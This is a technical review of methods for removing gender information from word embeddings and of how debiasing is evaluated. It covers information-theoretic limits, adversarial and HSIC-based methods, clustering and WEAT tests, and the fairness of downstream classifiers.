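In theory, gender can be removed from a whole vocabulary with little loss of information. Identifying one of 15,000 equally likely words takes 13.9 bits. If half of them lean female, making the vectors independent of gender loses only one of those bits. The method in *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* achieves this minimum loss by matching each word in one group with a word in the other and giving both the same new vector. When all the words are equally likely, any one-to-one matching works, so the method could pair *nurse* with *captain* and *lipstick* with *gearbox*, and scatter related words across the space.

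A scrambled table of word vectors can contain as many bits as a sensible one, so mutual information does not measure the semantic content that matters for word embeddings, where similar words should have similar vectors. The mutual-information limit shows that some content must be lost, but a method that reaches the limit may still have destroyed these similarities.

Reaching the limit requires the two groups to have the same list of word probabilities, in some order, which real data often don't satisfy. For other data, the method matches the groups approximately and maps some words at random. On GloVe, it left less information about gender than five existing methods did. A neural network could reconstruct the original vectors from the new ones about as well as it could after other nonlinear methods. Reconstruction is a closer measure of meaning than a count of bits, but it doesn't test whether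 the new vectors place similar words near each other.

### What the loss weights decide

A model with a single coordinate shows what the weight λ on the leakage loss does. Let t be 1 for male-leaning words and −1 for female-leaning ones. The encoder multiplies t by a number k, and the decoder copies the result. The reconstruction loss is (1 − k)², and let the leakage loss be k². Training minimises

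(1 − k)² + λk²,

which is lowest at k = 1/(1 + λ). A weight of 1 keeps half of t, and a weight of 9 keeps a tenth. No finite weight brings k to zero, because the reconstruction loss always pulls some of the attribute back in. An attacker needs only the sign of kt, so even a tenth reveals the attribute completely.

If the decoder receives t separately, it can reconstruct t perfectly whatever k is. The reconstruction loss no longer depends on k, and any positive λ gives k = 0. Simai and colleagues justify this design in general. If R is computed from the original vector X and is independent of Z, then

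I(X; R) = H(X | Z) − H(X | R, Z).

The first term on the right depends only on the data. The second is the uncertainty about X that remains when a decoder has both R and the attribute, so reducing it is the same as keeping more information.

The weight on the leakage loss still matters when content and attribute are related, because the loss then penalizes some of the content too. Simai and colleagues trained separate models with weights of 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 5 on BERT encodings of biographies, and plotted gender leakage against accuracy at predicting profession. Such a curve is more informative than a single setting, because a method that preserves more meaning than another but also leaks more may simply have a lower weight.

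### Removing the attribute gradually

Obliviator, which Akbari and colleagues published in March 2026, removes the attribute in rounds of two steps each, so one run produces a whole curve. It measures dependence with the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which adds up squared covariances between smooth functions of one variable and smooth functions of another. For suitable families of functions, HSIC is zero only if the variables are independent.

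1. A small encoder learns to reduce the HSIC between its output and the attribute. Its loss also rewards dependence on the original vectors, on the current round's input and, if labels are available, on a task such as predicting profession.
2. The program looks for functions of the encoder's output that vary strongly with the information to keep and have no covariance with the attribute. Their values become the input to the next round.

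The second step makes the useful content easier for the next encoder to find. The method did worse without this step or repeated rounds. When Akbari and colleagues trained one encoder in a single stage, accuracy in predicting both gender and profession fell at first, then levelled off and oscillated while some gender information remained. A deeper encoder did not solve this.

This table gives their sentiment accuracy on the dialect-labelled tweets. The split is the percentage of happy tweets that are in African-American English, and the percentage for sad tweets is 100 minus the split.

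| Attacker's accuracy on dialect | 50% split | 60% split | 70% split | 80% split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before removal | 75.4% | 75.6% | 74.2% | 72.4% |
| 75% | 75.3% | 74.7% | 73.9% | 70.4% |
| 65% | 74.8% | 72.9% | 68.8% | 64.1% |
| 55% | 74.5% | 69.6% | 62.8% | 57.8% |

With balanced data, removing most of the dialect information lowered task performance by less than a point. In the 80% split, it lowered performance by 14.6 points, and most of that drop came after the attacker's accuracy had fallen to 75%.

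The 80% split has the same proportions as the care and engineering words. If the test tweets are split the same way, no prediction of sentiment that is independent of dialect can be right more than 70% of the time. Accuracy after removal was well below that, although the original vectors were only 72.4% accurate. Another explanation, from Akbari and colleagues, is that a skewed sample misrepresents how dialect and sentiment are generally related, so the method removes information it could have kept. A list of gendered words that overrepresents certain topics could cause the same problem.

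Akbari and colleagues also found that how much meaning is lost depends on the model that produced the vectors. On biographies, the curve for GPT-2 was close to BERT's, while the newer LLaMA and DeepSeek models lost less accuracy on profession. With profession labels, DeepSeek's vectors lost only a little accuracy even as gender became unpredictable. They attribute this to better disentanglement, meaning that the newer models store gender and profession more separably. They inferred this from the models' capability and the curves, and did not measure it independently.

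Simai and colleagues later ran both Obliviator and their own method, which used no profession labels. The ranges for Obliviator in this table cover the versions with and without those labels.

| Source of the vectors | Attacker's accuracy on gender | Profession, Obliviator | Profession, Simai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | about 56% | 56–61% | 74% |
| GPT-2 | about 58% | 56–65% | 70% |
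| DeepSeek | about 57% | 50–70% | 76% |
| LLaMA | about 63% | 66–74% | 81% |

Obliviator's best result was higher on DeepSeek than on BERT, but its worst was lower, so this comparison only partly supports the claim about newer models. Every row uses the same biographies, with the same real association between gender and profession. The information limit therefore cannot explain the 13-point gap between the two methods on BERT, which means much of Obliviator's loss there was avoidable.

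The methods preserve content in different ways, which is one likely reason for the gap. Halving every vector leaves the vectors' mutual information with the originals unchanged but can change the HSIC, so maximising HSIC may preserve some kinds of content better than others. Obliviator rescales its vectors, which reduces this problem but does not eliminate it.

The exact figures are somewhat optimistic because Simai and colleagues report the best of five runs for each method. Their curves also rely on neural-network attackers. In one of Akbari and colleagues' tests, such attackers predicted gender no better than chance, while a support vector machine was still about 80% accurate. Both teams encoded whole texts, so their percentages may not apply to word vectors.

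### Increasing the overlap step by step

In October 2026, Simai and colleagues used artificial data to test their method when the attribute is related to the content, contrary to the assumption behind their guarantees. Each example starts from three independent random numbers, u₁, u₂ and u₃, which stand for content. The attribute depends on a score,

s = ρu₁ + √(1 − ρ²) · noise,

and has four values, one for each quarter of the score's distribution. When ρ = 0, the attribute is unrelated to the content. When ρ = 1, u₁ determines it completely. A fixed function combines the three numbers and the attribute into a vector of 16 numbers, and the method then has to remove the attribute from that vector.

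An attacker's accuracy stayed close to chance (25%) for every value of ρ. The two unrelated numbers, u₂ and u₃, remained almost perfectly predictable from the new vector. Only u₁ became harder to predict as ρ increased, but the change was gradual, and most of u₁ was still recoverable up to ρ = 0.5.

Much of that loss was unavoidable. A vector independent of the attribute can help predict u₁ only through differences within the four attribute groups. For these distributions, it can explain at most about 78% of the variance in u₁ when ρ = 0.5, and about 12% when ρ = 1. A reader who also knows the attribute may still be able to recover some of the missing content, such as the topic of the words that fit or break the stereotype.

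The experiment is encouraging because removing the attribute damaged only the information that overlapped with it. But only one of three cleanly separated numbers overlapped. In a word embedding, gender is related to many kinds of content, and nobody knows beforehand how strong each relationship is.

### Choosing what to remove

A method can also lose content unnecessarily because its signal for gender contains something else. Half-sibling regression, an older method without an adversary, predicts each neutral word's vector from the vectors of gendered words and subtracts the prediction. The trouble is that *bride* is about weddings as well as women. Roughly,

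bride ≈ wedding + female, and bridegroom ≈ wedding + male.

If the method uses *bride* as a signal for gender, it can remove wedding content from every word related to weddings. *Word Embeddings via Causal Inference* proposes instead using differences between paired words, such as *bride* − *bridegroom*, where most of the wedding content cancels out.

To compare the two signals, the researchers took four topic words and the 200 words closest to each in GloVe. They debiased each set of 200 words in both ways, then computed the average size of the words' dot products with their topic word.

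| Topic word | Original vectors | Using paired differences | Using whole gendered vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| *wedding* | 11.22 | 7.01 | 4.34 |
| *service* | 9.96 | 6.67 | 5.61 |
| *family* | 13.51 | 10.69 | 8.90 |
| *religion* | 20.27 | 13.59 | 9.85 |

The differences kept 62% of the original value for *wedding*, compared with 39% for whole vectors, and they did better for at least 99% of the individual words on every topic. The comparison is imperfect because the two versions also used different word lists and different kinds of regression. A dot product also falls when a vector gets shorter, even if its direction stays the same, so some of the apparent loss may not be a loss of meaning. Still, the largest gap was for *wedding*, as expected from the argument about *bride*.

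Adversarial training can remove other meaning along with gender when its word lists are unmatched. If the feminine list contains *bride* but the masculine list has no *bridegroom*, wedding content helps the adversary predict gender, so the encoder learns to hide that content. Hard debiasing avoids this problem because it estimates its gender direction from differences between paired words. Matched lists reduce the problem in adversarial training, but not for pairs that differ in more than gender.

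### What a similarity score can detect

Researchers usually check for lost meaning with word-similarity tests, but most of the word pairs in these tests have little to do with gender. Suppose embeddings score a correlation of 0.62 on a test of 353 pairs, only seven of which involve gender. If removal replaced the cosines of those seven with random numbers, the correlation would fall by about 2% on average, to roughly 0.61. A different sample of 353 pairs could easily change it by more than that.

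Similarity tests can detect general damage, such as the whole vocabulary collapsing into a small region where distances mean little. They are poor at detecting the loss that the information limit predicts, which is the loss of content that overlaps with the attribute. Scores can also rise for unrelated reasons, as they did when Haghighatkhah and colleagues deleted random directions.

Results from *Word Embeddings via Causal Inference* illustrate this. The last row gives the share of SemBias's forty harder items on which each set of vectors picked the definitional pair.

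| Test | GloVe | Hard debiasing | Half-sibling regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| WordSim-353 | 0.620 | 0.621 | 0.655 |
| MEN | 0.722 | 0.721 | 0.735 |
| SimLex-999 | 0.347 | 0.350 | 0.397 |
| SemBias, harder items | 57.5% | 32.5% | 10.0% |

Half-sibling regression improved all three similarity scores shown here, but its vectors scored below random guessing on recognising definitional gender. Similarity scores alone would not show this loss or the smaller one from hard debiasing.

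Language tasks can reveal other damage, but the measured loss depends on whether the model is retrained on the debiased vectors. A part-of-speech tagger trained on GloVe lost 7.8 F1 points when hard-debiased vectors replaced the originals, while a new tagger trained on the debiased vectors lost only 1.9. Most of the first drop therefore came from a mismatch between the old tagger and the new vectors, and a retrained tagger could still use the information in them. For Kaneko and Bollegala's vectors, the loss was 10.2 points without retraining and 0.7 with it.

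A test for lost content should focus on words where content and attribute overlap. One could train new classifiers to predict the topic of stereotyped words from the original and the altered vectors, and report accuracy separately for female-leaning and male-leaning words. One could also collect similarity ratings for pairs with the same lean, such as two care occupations or two items of clothing, since removal is most likely to disturb these. Tasks that depend on finer meaning are also useful. Substantial losses showed up in the relevance of search results in Webson and colleagues' work, and in human ratings of analogies in Shin and colleagues' work.

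Each of these tests needs a control that makes a similar change to the embeddings without targeting the attribute, such as random projections or an autoencoder with no debiasing losses. The difference in test results between the debiased embeddings and the control is the best estimate of how much meaning was lost by removing the attribute.

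## What do the standard tests of a debiased embedding miss?

Similarity tests can miss lost meaning, and the usual bias tests can miss leftover gender, because most of them look along a single direction. A word's projection on *he* − *she* does this by definition, and SemBias compares every word pair with that same difference. WEAT does it too, although its formula makes this harder to see. If all vectors have length 1, a word's association score is

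s(w, A, B) = w · (average vector of A − average vector of B),

so the test measures target words along the line between the two attribute lists. None of these tests can detect gender information that lies in other directions.

Gonen and Goldberg looked at where words lie relative to each other and concluded that hard debiasing and GN-GloVe mostly hide gender bias instead of removing it.

### Why *nurse* stays close to *receptionist*

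Take two words with vectors of length 1, a cosine of c, and components a and b along the gender direction. Hard debiasing removes both components and rescales the vectors, which changes the cosine to

(c − ab) / √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)).

This removes only the product ab, which is usually small, from the similarity. Suppose *nurse* has a component of −0.2, *receptionist* has −0.25, and their cosine is 0.5. The product is 0.05, and the new cosine is 0.47. Neither word leans towards *she* any more, but they are almost as close to each other as before.

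The effect is much larger for words that were barely similar to begin with. With the same two components and a cosine of 0.075, debiasing lowers the cosine to 0.026, a drop of 65%. Gender can therefore account for most of a weak similarity, which is why Bolukbasi and colleagues could attribute 67% of the similarity between *receptionist* and *softball* to gender. Most words still keep their nearest neighbours because those similarities are strong.

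### Clusters and neighbours

For their main test, Gonen and Goldberg took the 500 most male-leaning and 500 most female-leaning words in the original vectors, leaving out those that the debiasing methods list as gendered. They sorted the words into two clusters with k-means, which places two centres, then repeatedly assigns each word to the nearer centre and moves each centre to the average of its words. The score is the share of words whose cluster matches their original lean. The clusters have no labels, so the experimenter chooses the labelling that gives the higher score, which means the score is never below 50%.

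A second test counts how many of a word's nearest neighbours originally leaned male and correlates that count with the word's own original lean. A third test trains a classifier on the lean of 1,000 words and uses it to predict the lean of 4,000 others.

| Test | Hard debiasing, before and after | Plain GloVe and GN-GloVe |
|---|---|---|
| Clustering accuracy | 99.9% → 92.5% | 100% → 85.6% |
| Neighbour correlation | 0.741 → 0.686 | 0.773 → 0.736 |
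| Neighbour correlation, professions only | 0.747 → 0.606 | 0.820 → 0.792 |
| Classifier accuracy | 98.3% → 88.9% | 98.7% → 96.5% |

Every score fell, but most fell only slightly. Neither method is better on every test, since GN-GloVe has the lower clustering score and hard debiasing has the lower scores on the other three. The comparison is also rough because the two methods started from different vectors.

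*Evaluating Bias In Dutch Word Embeddings* (2020) repeated the clustering test on three Dutch embeddings, where hard debiasing lowered clustering accuracy by at most 0.6 percentage points. Shin and colleagues ran the clustering and neighbour tests on CF-Debias, which averages each word with its opposite-gender version. Of the methods they compared, CF-Debias had the lowest clustering accuracy and the weakest correlation between a profession's original gender lean and that of its neighbours. It can move a word differently depending on the word's gender code, so it can disturb clusters that a single projection leaves in place.

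### What a clustering score can and can't show

A high clustering score can reflect words' definitions or topics rather than stereotypes. The most female-leaning words in Gonen and Goldberg's experiment included *petite*, *mums*, *bra* and *breastfeeding*, and the most male-leaning ones included *rookie*, *burly* and *training camp*. *Mums* is female by definition but was missing from the list of gendered words. Many of the others belong to topics such as clothing or sport, which k-means could separate even if it had no other information about gender. A method that keeps sports words together will tend to score badly for that reason alone.

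Clustering professions gives very different results. *Mitigating Gender Bias in Contextual Word Embeddings* (2024) clustered the 50 most stereotyped professions and reported 58.3% accuracy in matching clusters to gender after hard debiasing, and 57.1% and 55.4% after two later methods. The score uses whichever assignment of gender labels to the clusters fits better, so random clusters of 50 to 100 words would average about 54–56%. The clusters therefore showed little sign of gender, though Gonen and Goldberg's neighbour test still gave a correlation of 0.606 for professions.

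The choice of embedding also matters. Gonen and Goldberg's 92.5% is for word2vec vectors, whereas hard-debiased GloVe scored 62.1% in Wang and colleagues' clustering test.

A low clustering score is weak evidence that gender information is gone, because k-means tends to split words along the direction in which they differ most. Suppose two female-leaning words are at (10, 1) and (−10, 1), and two male-leaning words are at (10, −1) and (−10, −1). The best two clusters divide the words by their first coordinate, so the score is 50%, no better than chance. But even a linear classifier can identify every word's lean from the sign of its second coordinate.

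The clustering test also loses value when a method is tuned to it. Wang and colleagues suspected that word frequency distorts the gender direction. When they duplicated the sentences containing *boy* in a training corpus and retrained GloVe, the length of *boy* − *girl* changed by 5.8%, while the length of *man* − *woman* changed by only 1.8%. Their method, Double-Hard Debias, therefore removes one more direction before hard debiasing. It tries each main direction of variation among the 1,000 words with the strongest gender lean, clusters the result, and keeps the direction that gives the lowest clustering accuracy. Low clustering accuracy on those words is therefore partly a result of how the direction was chosen.

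### Clustering after adversarial training

Gonen and Goldberg expected the adversarial method of Zhang and colleagues to fail in the same way, because it also defines gender by a single direction, but they did not test it. Kenna (2021) ran a small-scale version of that test in *Using Adversarial Debiasing to Remove Bias from Word Embeddings*.

Kenna trained 300-dimensional word2vec vectors on the text of *Metamorphosis*, Kafka's short novel, for 750 passes. Kenna then continued training for another 750 passes with an adversary that predicted each word's projection on *he* − *she* from its vector. Unlike Zhang and colleagues, Kenna changed the word vectors themselves. For comparison, Kenna applied a simple projection to the original vectors.

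| Vectors | Clustering accuracy | Neighbour correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.4% | 0.884 |
| After projection | 88.9% | 0.693 |
| After adversarial training | 66% | 0.431 |

Projection did about as well here as in Gonen and Goldberg's experiment, which suggests that the tests behave similarly on a small vocabulary. Adversarial training did much better on both tests. Kenna also tried other adversary settings, and all of them beat projection.

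Most seriously, Kenna did not test whether the vectors kept their meaning. Replacing every vector with random numbers would bring clustering accuracy close to 50% and the correlation close to zero, which would look like an even better result.

The adversarial vectors also had twice as much training as the others. Word vectors can keep moving during training, and the tests label words by their lean in the older vectors, so the extra passes could have weakened the match even without the adversary. A control with 1,500 ordinary passes would have separated the two effects. There is some reason to suspect the extra training, because the adversary's target was the projection w · g, which a linear function can compute exactly from w. If the targets are up to date, such an adversary fails only when the projections hardly vary, which is close to what hard debiasing already achieves. Kenna updated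 the targets every ten passes, so between updates training could also favor vectors that made their recent projections harder to predict, but it is not obvious why this would break up the clusters.

The data were also very limited. Only 1,312 words appeared at least twice in the novel, and the clustering test used 400 of them, or 30%, so some of the 400 probably had little gender lean. Both methods took the gender direction from *he* and *she* alone. In a story with a handful of characters, the difference between those two vectors may partly reflect the difference between scenes about Gregor and scenes about his sister. Kenna acknowledged that the small corpus limits what the experiment can show about adversarial debiasing in general, and called for larger-scale tests.

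The 66% also can't be compared with scores from other vectors. It is far below the 88.9% for projection in the same experiment but above the 62.1% that Wang and colleagues got from hard-debiased GloVe.

### One method, three scores

Published SemBias scores for hard-debiased GloVe differ widely, even though the test's fixed set of 440 items should make scores easier to compare. For each set of vectors, the table gives the shares of items on which the definitional pair and the stereotyped pair were selected. The last column covers the forty items with held-out pairs.

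| Source | Definitional | Stereotyped | Definitional, forty items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GloVe, all four papers | 80.2% | 10.9% | 57.5% |
| Hard debiasing, Zhao and colleagues | 84.1% | 6.4% | 25% |
| Hard debiasing, Kaneko and Bollegala | 84.1% | 9.5% | 25% |
| Hard debiasing, Shin and colleagues | 87.95% | 8.4% | 50% |
| Hard debiasing, Gaci and colleagues | 76.36% | 15.9% | 2.5% |

The first two hard-debiasing rows seem to be the same result with two columns swapped. Zhao and colleagues report 6.4% for stereotyped pairs and 9.5% for unrelated ones, and Kaneko and Bollegala report the reverse. At least one table must be wrong. The other results actually differ, even on whether hard debiasing makes stereotyped choices rarer or more common.

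All four papers give the same scores for plain GloVe, so the starting vectors probably don't explain why their scores for hard-debiased GloVe differ. Scores also agree for methods tested with ready-made vectors, such as GN-GloVe, which scores 97.7% in all three papers that include it. The differences must come from how each team ran hard debiasing on GloVe. For example, the teams may have exempted different gendered words.

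A difference of that kind could greatly change the score on the forty items, because they rest on just two definitional pairs. Each pair has one cosine with *he* − *she*, which all twenty of its items use. If one pair's cosine is higher than every competing pair's and the other's is higher than none, the score is 50%. The forty items are therefore more like a sample of two, and wrongly treating a single word as neutral could lower a method's score by up to half.

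The other 400 items use pairs from the lists that trained GN-GloVe. GN-GloVe scored 97.7% overall, or 430 of 440 items, and 75% on the held-out items, or 30 of 40. It therefore made all ten of its mistakes on held-out pairs and none on items whose definitional pair it had trained on. The same calculation from Zhao and colleagues' results gives hard debiasing 90% on the 400 items, up from 82.5% for plain GloVe. Its overall score rose despite the drop on the 40 held-out items because the other group is ten times as large.

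### When WEAT disagrees

A debiased embedding can do very well on SemBias and no better than before on WEAT. In Shin and colleagues' comparison, GN-GloVe's effect size for the association of career words with men and family words with women was 1.635, slightly higher than plain GloVe's 1.605. This is partly because GN-GloVe is designed to keep stereotyped associations in its reserved coordinate. SemBias only tests which of four pairs best matches *he* − *she*, so a method can score well by aligning *waiter* − *waitress* more closely with that difference, without moving *career* or *family*.

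The effect size also hides how strong the associations are. It is

(average s over X − average s over Y) / (standard deviation of s over all the target words).

Suppose every career word has an association score of 0.10 and every family word has −0.10. The averages differ by 0.20 and the standard deviation across all the words is 0.10, so the effect size is 2. If debiasing shrinks the scores to 0.01 and −0.01, the effect size is still 2. It measures how cleanly the two sets separate, so it doesn't change when a method weakens every association by the same factor.

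The effect size can be misleading when a method brings all the scores close to zero, because the formula then divides one tiny number by another. Shin and colleagues found an effect size of −0.747 for science and arts after hard debiasing, which would mean that science words now lean female, but the associations behind that number may be too small to matter. Papers that report an effect size should also give the difference before dividing.

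WEAT results also depend on the attribute words. For maths and arts, Shin and colleagues used gendered words and found no significant bias in GN-GloVe, with an effect size of −0.169. Wang and colleagues used first names and found a significant effect size of 1.21. Gonen and Goldberg also used names, because the debiasing methods handle words like *girl* and *brother* directly. They found significant associations for both methods in all three of their tests. WEAT measures words along the line between its two attribute lists, so replacing gendered words with names changes the direction it measures.

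### What projection removes

These measures can disagree widely. In the June 2026 geometric study by Kresin and colleagues, removing the first principal component of the gendered pairs nearly eliminated the projection of neutral words on the gender direction, but WEAT scores changed erratically.

Kresin and colleagues also removed each component by itself. Only removing the first had much effect on the projection, and no single removal had much effect on WEAT. They concluded that direct bias lies mostly in one direction, while the associations that WEAT measures are spread over many directions.

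The projection result is nearly true by construction, since the first component is the usual estimate of the gender direction, and removing a direction from a vector leaves no projection on it. The WEAT result is more informative and fits the formula at the start of this section, because removing a component cancels an association only to the extent that the direction between the attribute lists lies along that component. The study did not include clustering or a classifier, so it does not show how much gender information an attacker could still recover.

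Its evidence that gender occupies few dimensions also depends on the word pairs. The first five components accounted for nearly 80% of the variation, but the differences between the words in n pairs can span at most n directions, so a short list makes any attribute appear to occupy few dimensions. A better test would compare these pairs with pairs that have no consistent relationship.

### The choice of words

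Antoniak and Mimno (2021), in *Bad Seeds*, made that comparison with vectors trained on *New York Times* articles. The first component dominated for pairs such as *man*/*woman* and *he*/*she*. For random pairs, the variation explained by each component declined gradually. No component dominated when the same gendered words were shuffled into different pairs. A shuffled pair such as *man*/*mother* differs in parenthood as well as gender, so the differences no longer point the same way. For words about social class, however, the first component explained more of the variation in the shuffled pairs than in the intended ones. A dominant component therefore does not prove that the pairs have isolated the intended attribute.

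Antoniak and Mimno collected 178 lists of seed words, the words that define an attribute or a stereotype in a test, from 18 influential papers. Seven of the papers reused lists from earlier work, and many gave little or no reason for their choices. Some lists contained the association they were supposed to measure. One list for domestic work included *mom* and *mum*, so any test that used it would associate domestic work with women. One list for women consisted of words such as *nanny*, *librarians* and *socialite*.

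One comparison tested how much the choice of word list matters by using six lists of female words to measure whether book reviews associate women with unpleasantness more in one genre than in another. The lists gave similar results for reviews of romance novels but widely varying results for history and biography, so a researcher could reach different conclusions about the two genres depending on the list. Pretrained vectors from a large news corpus showed similar variation, so the problem is not limited to small collections of text.

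Word frequency and overlap between word lists can also affect results. Two lists of common surnames, one meant to represent Black Americans and the other White Americans, both contained *Harris* and *Robinson*. A test built on them could hardly distinguish the two groups, so a low bias score would be weak evidence that the embedding is unbiased.

Researchers have no agreed way to settle such disputes. *Trustworthy Social Bias Measurement* (2022) found that the field has no standard for what evidence a bias measure needs to be trusted. Antoniak and Mimno recommend tracing where each list came from, publishing it in full with the reasons for it, and repeating the measurement with alternative lists. For SemBias, that would mean many more held-out definitional pairs and a separate score for each.

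The tests also rely on binary labels, a problem that adding more words would not solve. The clustering test labels words as male-leaning or female-leaning by their projection on *he* − *she*, so *nurse* and *breastfeeding* get the same label, although the first reflects a stereotype and the second mostly a fact about bodies. It also leaves out words with a moderate lean, which are most of the vocabulary. None of these tests can detect how an embedding represents people who are neither men nor women, because the word lists contrast only male and female terms. An embedding could place words for non-binary people close to insults and still get a perfect score on SemBias, the gender versions of WEAT and the clustering test.

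## Do systems built on debiased embeddings treat people more equally?

SemBias, WEAT and the clustering test all measure bias in the vectors themselves, but people deal with the systems that use those vectors, such as search engines and programs that rank job applicants. Debiased vectors narrowed the WinoBias gap in coreference resolution. Results on other tasks are more mixed, and in one early experiment hard debiasing made the system less fair.

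### Predicting occupations from biographies

Prost, Thain and Bolukbasi (2019), in *Debiasing Embeddings for Reduced Gender Bias in Text Classification*, trained a neural network to predict which of 28 occupations a person had from a short online biography. The dataset contained 397,340 biographies. They represented the words in each biography with 100-dimensional GloVe vectors, which stayed fixed during training.

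They measured bias as the gap between men and women in the true positive rate (here, the share of people in an occupation whom the network classifies correctly), averaged over all 28 occupations.

Prost and colleagues tested hard debiasing and a version they called strong debiasing, which removes the gender direction from every word instead of only from gender-neutral ones. Together with the equalizing step, this gives paired words such as *he* and *she* the same vector. For comparison, they also deleted gendered words from the text. They trained a separate classifier to predict gender from the network's last layer.

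| Input | Accuracy on occupation | Average gap | Accuracy on gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 81.8% | 0.091 | 86% |
| GloVe, gendered words deleted | 80.4% | 0.070 | 68% |
| Hard debiasing | 80.7% | 0.119 | 88% |
| Strong debiasing | 81.7% | 0.069 | 66% |

Hard debiasing widened the gap by about 30%. Prost and colleagues think it made gender easier to detect. About 95% of the words in a biography are neutral, and their small, varied gender components partly mask those of the few gendered words. Hard debiasing removes this masking because it strips the gender components from neutral words but keeps them in gendered words.

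Suppose 5% of the words in each biography are gendered, with an average gender component of 0.4 for men and −0.4 for women. These words shift the biography's average by 0.02 or −0.02. If the neutral words add random noise to that average with a standard deviation of 0.03, the sign of the average matches the person's gender about 75% of the time, compared with 100% without the noise.

The results on real biographies fit this account. The average component separated men from women clearly when taken over the gendered words, but not over all words. But the network can weight words unequally, so even with plain GloVe it can learn to give weight to *she* and ignore the rest. This may be why accuracy in predicting gender rose only from 86% to 88%.

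Strong debiasing worked mainly because of equalizing. Removing the gender direction from every word without equalizing gave a gap of 0.103, larger than plain GloVe's, while equalizing alone gave 0.080. Even with the gender direction removed, *he* and *she* evidently still differed enough for the network to distinguish them.

More thorough removal reduces accuracy more. Saillenfest and Lemberger trained occupation classifiers on BERT vectors after applying LEOPARD, their density-matching method. Their score squares the gaps before averaging, so it isn't comparable with the one above. Keeping 250 dimensions lowered this score from 0.156 to 0.106 and accuracy from 79.5% to 70.1%. The remaining gaps were only weakly correlated with how many women worked in an occupation (0.13, down from 0.84). With 50 dimensions, a neural network could barely predict gender, but the score was still 0.082 and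 accuracy fell to 54.1%.

Part of that remainder may be sampling noise, since some occupations have fewer than 300 biographies of one gender. The true positive rates can also stay unequal if the embeddings still reveal gender among people in the same occupation.

### What a later model can do with a gender coordinate

A reserved dimension can create the same problem as hard debiasing. ADV-GloVe keeps the gender coordinate only for words with gendered definitions, so the few such words in a biography give a clean signal of gender. A network trained on these vectors can use that signal whenever gender helps it fit its training labels. Prost and colleagues did not test such vectors, so this is a prediction from their result.

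Someone who doesn't need gender information can neutralize the gender coordinate for every word, including *he* and *she*. The projection experiment suggests that this may not be enough if the two words still differ in other coordinates, as they can in GN-GloVe. The shared semantic codes in CF-Debias are closer to equalizing, but its final vectors for gendered words still contain gender.

Coreference resolution is different because it needs gender information. A program that can't distinguish *he* from *she* loses a legitimate clue to whether a pronoun refers to someone's mother or father. A coordinate reserved for gender is most useful when its users know whether their task needs that information.

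### Do bias scores predict what a system does?

In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2020), Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues tested whether embeddings with less bias on WEAT produce fairer systems. They trained hundreds of models for coreference in English and for detecting hate speech in English and Spanish tweets. They used embeddings from word2vec and fastText, which builds a word's vector partly from the vectors of its letter sequences.

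They both reduced and increased the bias to get a range of WEAT scores. One method removed up to 5% of the training text. To reduce bias, it removed sentences that fit a stereotype, such as "She was a talented housekeeper", and to increase bias, sentences that went against one. The other method changed finished vectors, moving *she* away from *housekeeper* and towards *analyst*, or the reverse. They avoided projection methods because these leave a word's neighbours mostly unchanged, and so might improve WEAT without affecting the systems built on the embeddings.

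They then compared WEAT scores with the differences in precision and recall between groups.

- **English coreference.** Lower WEAT bias went with smaller gaps for word2vec, a moderate correlation. There was no significant correlation for fastText.
- **English hate speech.** There was no overall correlation. For recall, the correlation was positive when they changed the vectors and negative when they changed the text.
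- **Spanish hate speech.** There was no general positive correlation for bias concerning women or migrants, and some correlations were negative.

Even the direction of bias could depend on the embedding algorithm. Before any debiasing, precision on English hate speech with fastText was 10 points higher for tweets targeting men than for tweets targeting women, but with word2vec it was 4 points lower.

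Coreference probably gave the clearest result because WEAT and WinoBias both use words about careers. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) followed up by taking the WEAT word lists from the task data. The correlation with WinoBias became moderate to high, but hate speech still showed little or none. Matching the words therefore explains some of the 2020 result, but an embedding with a WEAT score of zero still had a WinoBias gap of about 10 points.

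*Choose Your Lenses* (2022) found a similar dependence on data in language models. An internal bias score that correlated strongly with bias in a task no longer did so when computed on a different data set. A good score can be useful evidence about a closely matched task, but it can't replace testing the system itself.

### Harm without a changed decision

A stereotype can do harm even if no decision changes. *Addressing Bias in LLMs* (Peña, Fierrez and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes allocational harm, such as unfairly denying someone a job, from representational harm, which includes portraying a group less favourably. A writing tool that suggests *nurse* for women and *doctor* for men could do representational harm without affecting anyone's job application.

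There is good reason not to judge embeddings only by classification accuracy. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues acknowledged that they tested only classification tasks and that systems that generate text might give different results. They also considered WEAT useful for describing bias in human writing. However, Peña and colleagues connect representational harm to situations in which a system reproduces a biased association. If nobody sees the vectors, what the system shows people is still the best evidence of that harm.

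### When a word's vector depends on its sentence

GloVe gives *nurse* the same vector in every sentence. A model such as BERT starts with a fixed vector, then changes it in each layer. A step called attention adds a weighted mixture of information from the vectors of the other words in the sentence.

Debiasing the input vectors cannot guarantee that the final ones are free of gender, because later layers can add gender information from context. Suppose debiasing has set the gender coordinate of *nurse* to 0, while *she* has −1. In "The nurse said she was tired", an attention step that adds 0.3 times the vector of *she* gives *nurse* a gender coordinate of −0.3. Here the coordinate reflects a fact about this nurse, not a stereotype. Later layers can also add gender information from a person's name or the name of a women's college.

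An alternative is to retrain the whole model. Hossain, Haque and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Gender Bias in Encoder-Based Transformer Models*, continued training BERT on news sentences paired with gender-swapped copies. They had BERT fill in the pronoun in sentences such as "___ dreams of being a good engineer", using 60 occupations. Their score is the absolute value of log₂(P(he)/P(she)), averaged over the occupations. It fell from 1.27 to 0.08, which means the more likely pronoun was typically about 2.4 times as likely as the other before the extra training and about 1.06 times as likely afterward.

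The training sentences contained the same 60 occupations as the test, so the result may not extend to other occupations. The only later task was judging whether film reviews were positive, and accuracy stayed at about 92%. This suggests the model remained useful, but it doesn't show whether any system treated women and men more equally.

### Grammatical gender

In Spanish, *luna* (moon) is grammatically feminine and *sol* (sun) is masculine. A model needs this information to choose the right articles and adjectives, but the same information can distort bias tests. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues found that the Spanish translation of WEAT used mostly feminine nouns for both science and art, including *ciencia* and *escultura*. They replaced many of these nouns with words that have both forms, such as *científico* and *científica*.

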